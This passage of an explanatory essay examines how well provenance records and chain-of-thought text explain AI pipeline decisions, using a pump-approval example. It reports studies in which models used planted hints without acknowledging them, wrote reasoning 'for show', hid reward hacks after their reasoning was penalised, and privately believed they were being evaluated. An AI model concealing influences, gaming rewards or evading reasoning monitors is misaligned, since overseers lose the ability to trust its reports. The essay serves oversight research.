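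The dependency graph also helps with erasure because it shows which conclusions the pipeline drew from someone's data. But the company has to know whether the request covers a source or a fact. The clinic in Chalef's example could delete the intake chat and keep the penicillin allergy on file. If the patient asks it to erase the allergy itself and the law requires the clinic to comply, it can't keep the allergy on the grounds that other sources support it. It must also look for conclusions that reveal the allergy, such as a note to avoid certain antibiotics.

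## How much does such a record reveal about the model itself?

A dependency graph treats each model call as a single step. Suppose one call reads the lab report, the certificate, the parts list and the memo, and returns "pump P is acceptable". A complete record contains the call's full input and output, and ablation tests can show which documents the answer depends on. But the record doesn't show how the model reached that answer. The model might have applied something like r1 and r3, or it might have returned "acceptable" because most pumps are acceptable.

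In a provenance polynomial, the prompt and the model version together get one token, just as the rule r3 does. An engineer can read r3 to see what it does, but the model's token stands for billions of numbers, called *weights*, which nobody can read that way. The graph therefore shows the path between calls but not how the model produced its output within each call.

A record that keeps only the evidence for each conclusion explains even less. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can produce the same evidence graph, so an auditor can't reconstruct what the agent did from that graph.

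### The case for relying on the path

In 2022 Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued that people should supervise how an AI system works, not just its outcomes. Outcomes can take a long time to appear. A pump that should not have been approved may run for years before it fails, but a person can check today whether each step towards the approval makes sense. Ought also warned that a system trained only on outcomes may learn to exploit whatever measure its trainers use. That year, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed *externalized reasoning oversight*, in which a model reasons in readable text and an overseer checks the text.

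*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked better than feedback on the final answer alone.

The argument is strongest for the links between calls, because ordinary software controls them. If a call receives only c1 and the parts list, the memo can't have influenced it except through c1, whatever happened inside the model. Links within a call have no such guarantee, because the model only declares them in the text it writes.

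### Does the model reason as it writes?

Many models now write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

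Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. This is an ablation test in reverse, since it adds an input instead of removing one. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. Five of the hints consisted of added text, and they produced 10,276 switches:

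| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
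| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge more of them.

A pipeline with a memory routinely gives the model something similar to the hint that models acknowledged least often. When the software puts the stored conclusion c1 into a prompt, the model sees what the pipeline concluded before. It may defer to c1 and then write reasoning that cites only the parts list. The record of the path is more dependable than the model's own account in this respect, because a log of the call would still include c1 in the read set, and an engineer could remove it and run the step again.

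The percentages are rough. The keyword rules counted any mention of the professor, while the judge model had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion, and the two methods differ by 43 points on that hint. Nobody labelled the cases by hand to check which method was more accurate. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues', perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Helpful hints may also go unmentioned more often than misleading ones. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

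How much a record reveals also depends on which text the pipeline saves. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought mentioned it and none of the answers did. A pipeline that stores only the answer will lose most of these mentions. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so a pipeline cannot always store the full chain of thought.

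A chain of thought can also mislead about when the model settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped two large models at various points in their reasoning and tried to predict their final answers in three ways:

1. A *probe*, which is a small program trained to read the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text), predicted the answer.
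2. The researchers made the model answer at once, without finishing its reasoning.
3. A second model read the reasoning so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer.

On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the first two methods were accurate from near the start, well before the reader of the text could name an answer, yet the model kept writing as if it were still working the problem out. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved roughly together, which suggests the model needed the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues measured how far the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's, with 0 meaning that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the science questions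 was also for show.

They then used the probe to stop the reasoning once it confidently predicted the answer. This cut the text by up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy. Some of the text was still informative, since passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden realisation appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the expected answer.

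An engineer can test a single chain of thought in a similar way by treating it as an input. In earlier experiments that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely across tasks. If a verdict on pump P stays the same after the engineer deletes or corrupts the reasoning, the reasoning is a poor explanation of the verdict.

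### How training can hide the reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative without meaning to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in question were *reward hacks*, which earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

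| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the suspicious features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, because there were more hacks and a larger share of them went unmentioned. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

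A pipeline's developers could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose they fine-tune a model to approve pumps and penalise any reasoning that mentions delivery dates, because the memo should not affect the safety decision. The model might stop mentioning the memo but still rely on it. Removing the memo from the call would work better, because the software can enforce that removal.

A model's reasoning may omit what influenced its answer even when training doesn't target the reasoning directly. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint. The models learned to use it but mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

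More reassuringly, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reports that tests of leading models found little ability to control their written reasoning. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request is probably less able to hide something in it. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than other models, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

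Newer models may rely less on written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that it can help to catch bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the computation, as long as the two tend to be correlated. A statement in the reasoning that the memo mattered gives an auditor good reason to run an ablation test, but the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that the memo didn't matter.

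### Knowledge in the weights

Even a full list of a call's inputs leaves out what the model learned in training. Suppose the parts list gives the grade of steel in pump P, and the model approves the pump partly because an engineering handbook in its training data rated that grade safe up to 300 °C. The publisher later retracts the rating. The handbook is in neither the read set nor the dependency graph, so the retraction won't invalidate the approval. Abbas and colleagues found, using altered passages, that a model may also cite a supplied document for an answer that came from training.

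Tracing such an answer back to the handbook is hard. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a review of 95 publications on the origins of models' data, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain that training turns text into weights, which don't link back to the documents they came from. Major developers also keep their training data secret, and many models now learn from text that other models wrote, which adds a second layer of unknown sources.

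Some tools help when the training data is public. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in the training data that match parts of an OLMo model's answer word for word. This resembles where-provenance, because it shows where the same words occur. OLMoTrace can't show that the model learned the statement from a matching passage, and it will miss a source that the model has paraphrased.

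Other methods of *training-data attribution* try to measure influence by estimating how an answer's probability would change if a given document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without the document would give an exact test, but doing this for every answer is far too expensive, so these methods approximate the result. They also face the problem of the lab report and the certificate on a much larger scale. One public training set that Hohensinner and colleagues mention contains up to 15 trillion tokens. If hundreds of websites copied the handbook's rating, removing the handbook alone would probably change nothing.

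For the same reasons, nobody can withdraw a training document by editing a graph. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, and each adjustment starts from weights shaped by all the earlier text. No part of the final weights comes from the handbook alone, so the handbook has no token to set to zero. The only token is for the whole model version, and setting it to zero would withdraw every conclusion the model drew, including thousands that have nothing to do with steel.

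*Unlearning* methods try to remove the effect of chosen data by adjusting the weights of a finished model. Hohensinner and colleagues surveyed work up to March 2025 and found no general way to erase someone's data from a trained model. In 2026, the adjustment tested in *MEMOREPAIR* suppressed deleted material almost as well as retraining, but that material had entered the model through fine-tuning, which is an easier case than a fact absorbed from many sources during the original training. Suppression is also weaker than removal, since researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material by training a model a little further or by compressing its weights.

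Even perfect unlearning wouldn't repair the pipeline's stored conclusions. It would produce a new model, in effect a new rule, but the old model's approval of pump P would stay in the records. The manufacturer would still have to find the affected conclusions. Without a link to follow, it could search for conclusions about that grade of steel, pick out those from models trained before the retraction, and rerun the steps with the corrected rating in the prompt. The corrected rating would then be an observation with its own token, so the pipeline could track any later correction to it.

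### Looking inside a call

*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. In principle, it could split one opaque step into smaller ones that an engineer can inspect. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking it into understandable parts. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now focuses on safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

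One of the more promising tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

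Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In the pump example, such a tool might show that the model was considering late deliveries when it reached its verdict, although its reasoning mentioned only the lab report.

However, training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being accurate or readable. A description could be detailed enough to reconstruct an activation and still include something false. Even a correct description shows only that information was present in the activation. The memo's contents could appear there without affecting the verdict, just as the memo can be in the read set but not in the dependency set. To test for influence, a researcher would have to alter the activation and see whether the verdict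 changed.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A pipeline that stores their output should therefore label it as an inferred link and record the tool's version.

Most pipelines can't use these tools, because a company that accesses a model through a provider's interface never receives the activations. A manufacturer that runs an open model on its own machines has more options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with finished translators for several popular open models.

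### Would smaller steps help?

If nobody can see how a model reaches its answer within a call, a pipeline can give each call less to do. One call might read the lab report and decide whether batch 7 passed, a second might read the parts list, and a third might combine the results. Each answer would then be short enough for a person to check against one document.

Young cites experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which breaking a question into sub-questions made the stated reasoning more faithful. In the strictest version, the model answered each sub-question in a separate call that didn't include the others, so a misleading remark in the original question couldn't affect those answers. Accuracy was generally lower than with an ordinary chain of thought, though sometimes close to it.

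Splitting a task into smaller steps can reduce accuracy because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a conclusion needs ten steps and each is right 98% of the time, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time, assuming independent errors. A single call that is right 90% of the time would do better. But if reviewers catch and correct nine in ten of the errors, each step will be right 99.8% of the time and the whole chain about 98%. So smaller steps can improve accuracy, but only if someone checks them, which takes time or further model calls.

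The other loss comes from separating documents that make sense only together. Suppose the memo about delivery dates mentions that the supplier ran out of batch 7 and sent batch 8 instead. A model given all four documents might detect that the parts list could be wrong. A pipeline that leaves the memo out of every call, because no rule concerns delivery dates, will approve the pump and still produce a complete record.

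Smaller steps may also make the reasoning within each call less informative. Boppana and colleagues found more reasoning for show on easy questions than on harder ones, and splitting a task produces easier questions. But a reviewer who can compare "batch 7 passed" with a sentence in the lab report doesn't need the model's reasoning.

Taken to its limit, this approach becomes the hybrid design, in which a rule engine draws the conclusions. Young notes that a similar method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as symbols. For those questions, a manufacturer could run both the divided pipeline and a single call with every document, and have an engineer review the pumps on which the two disagree.
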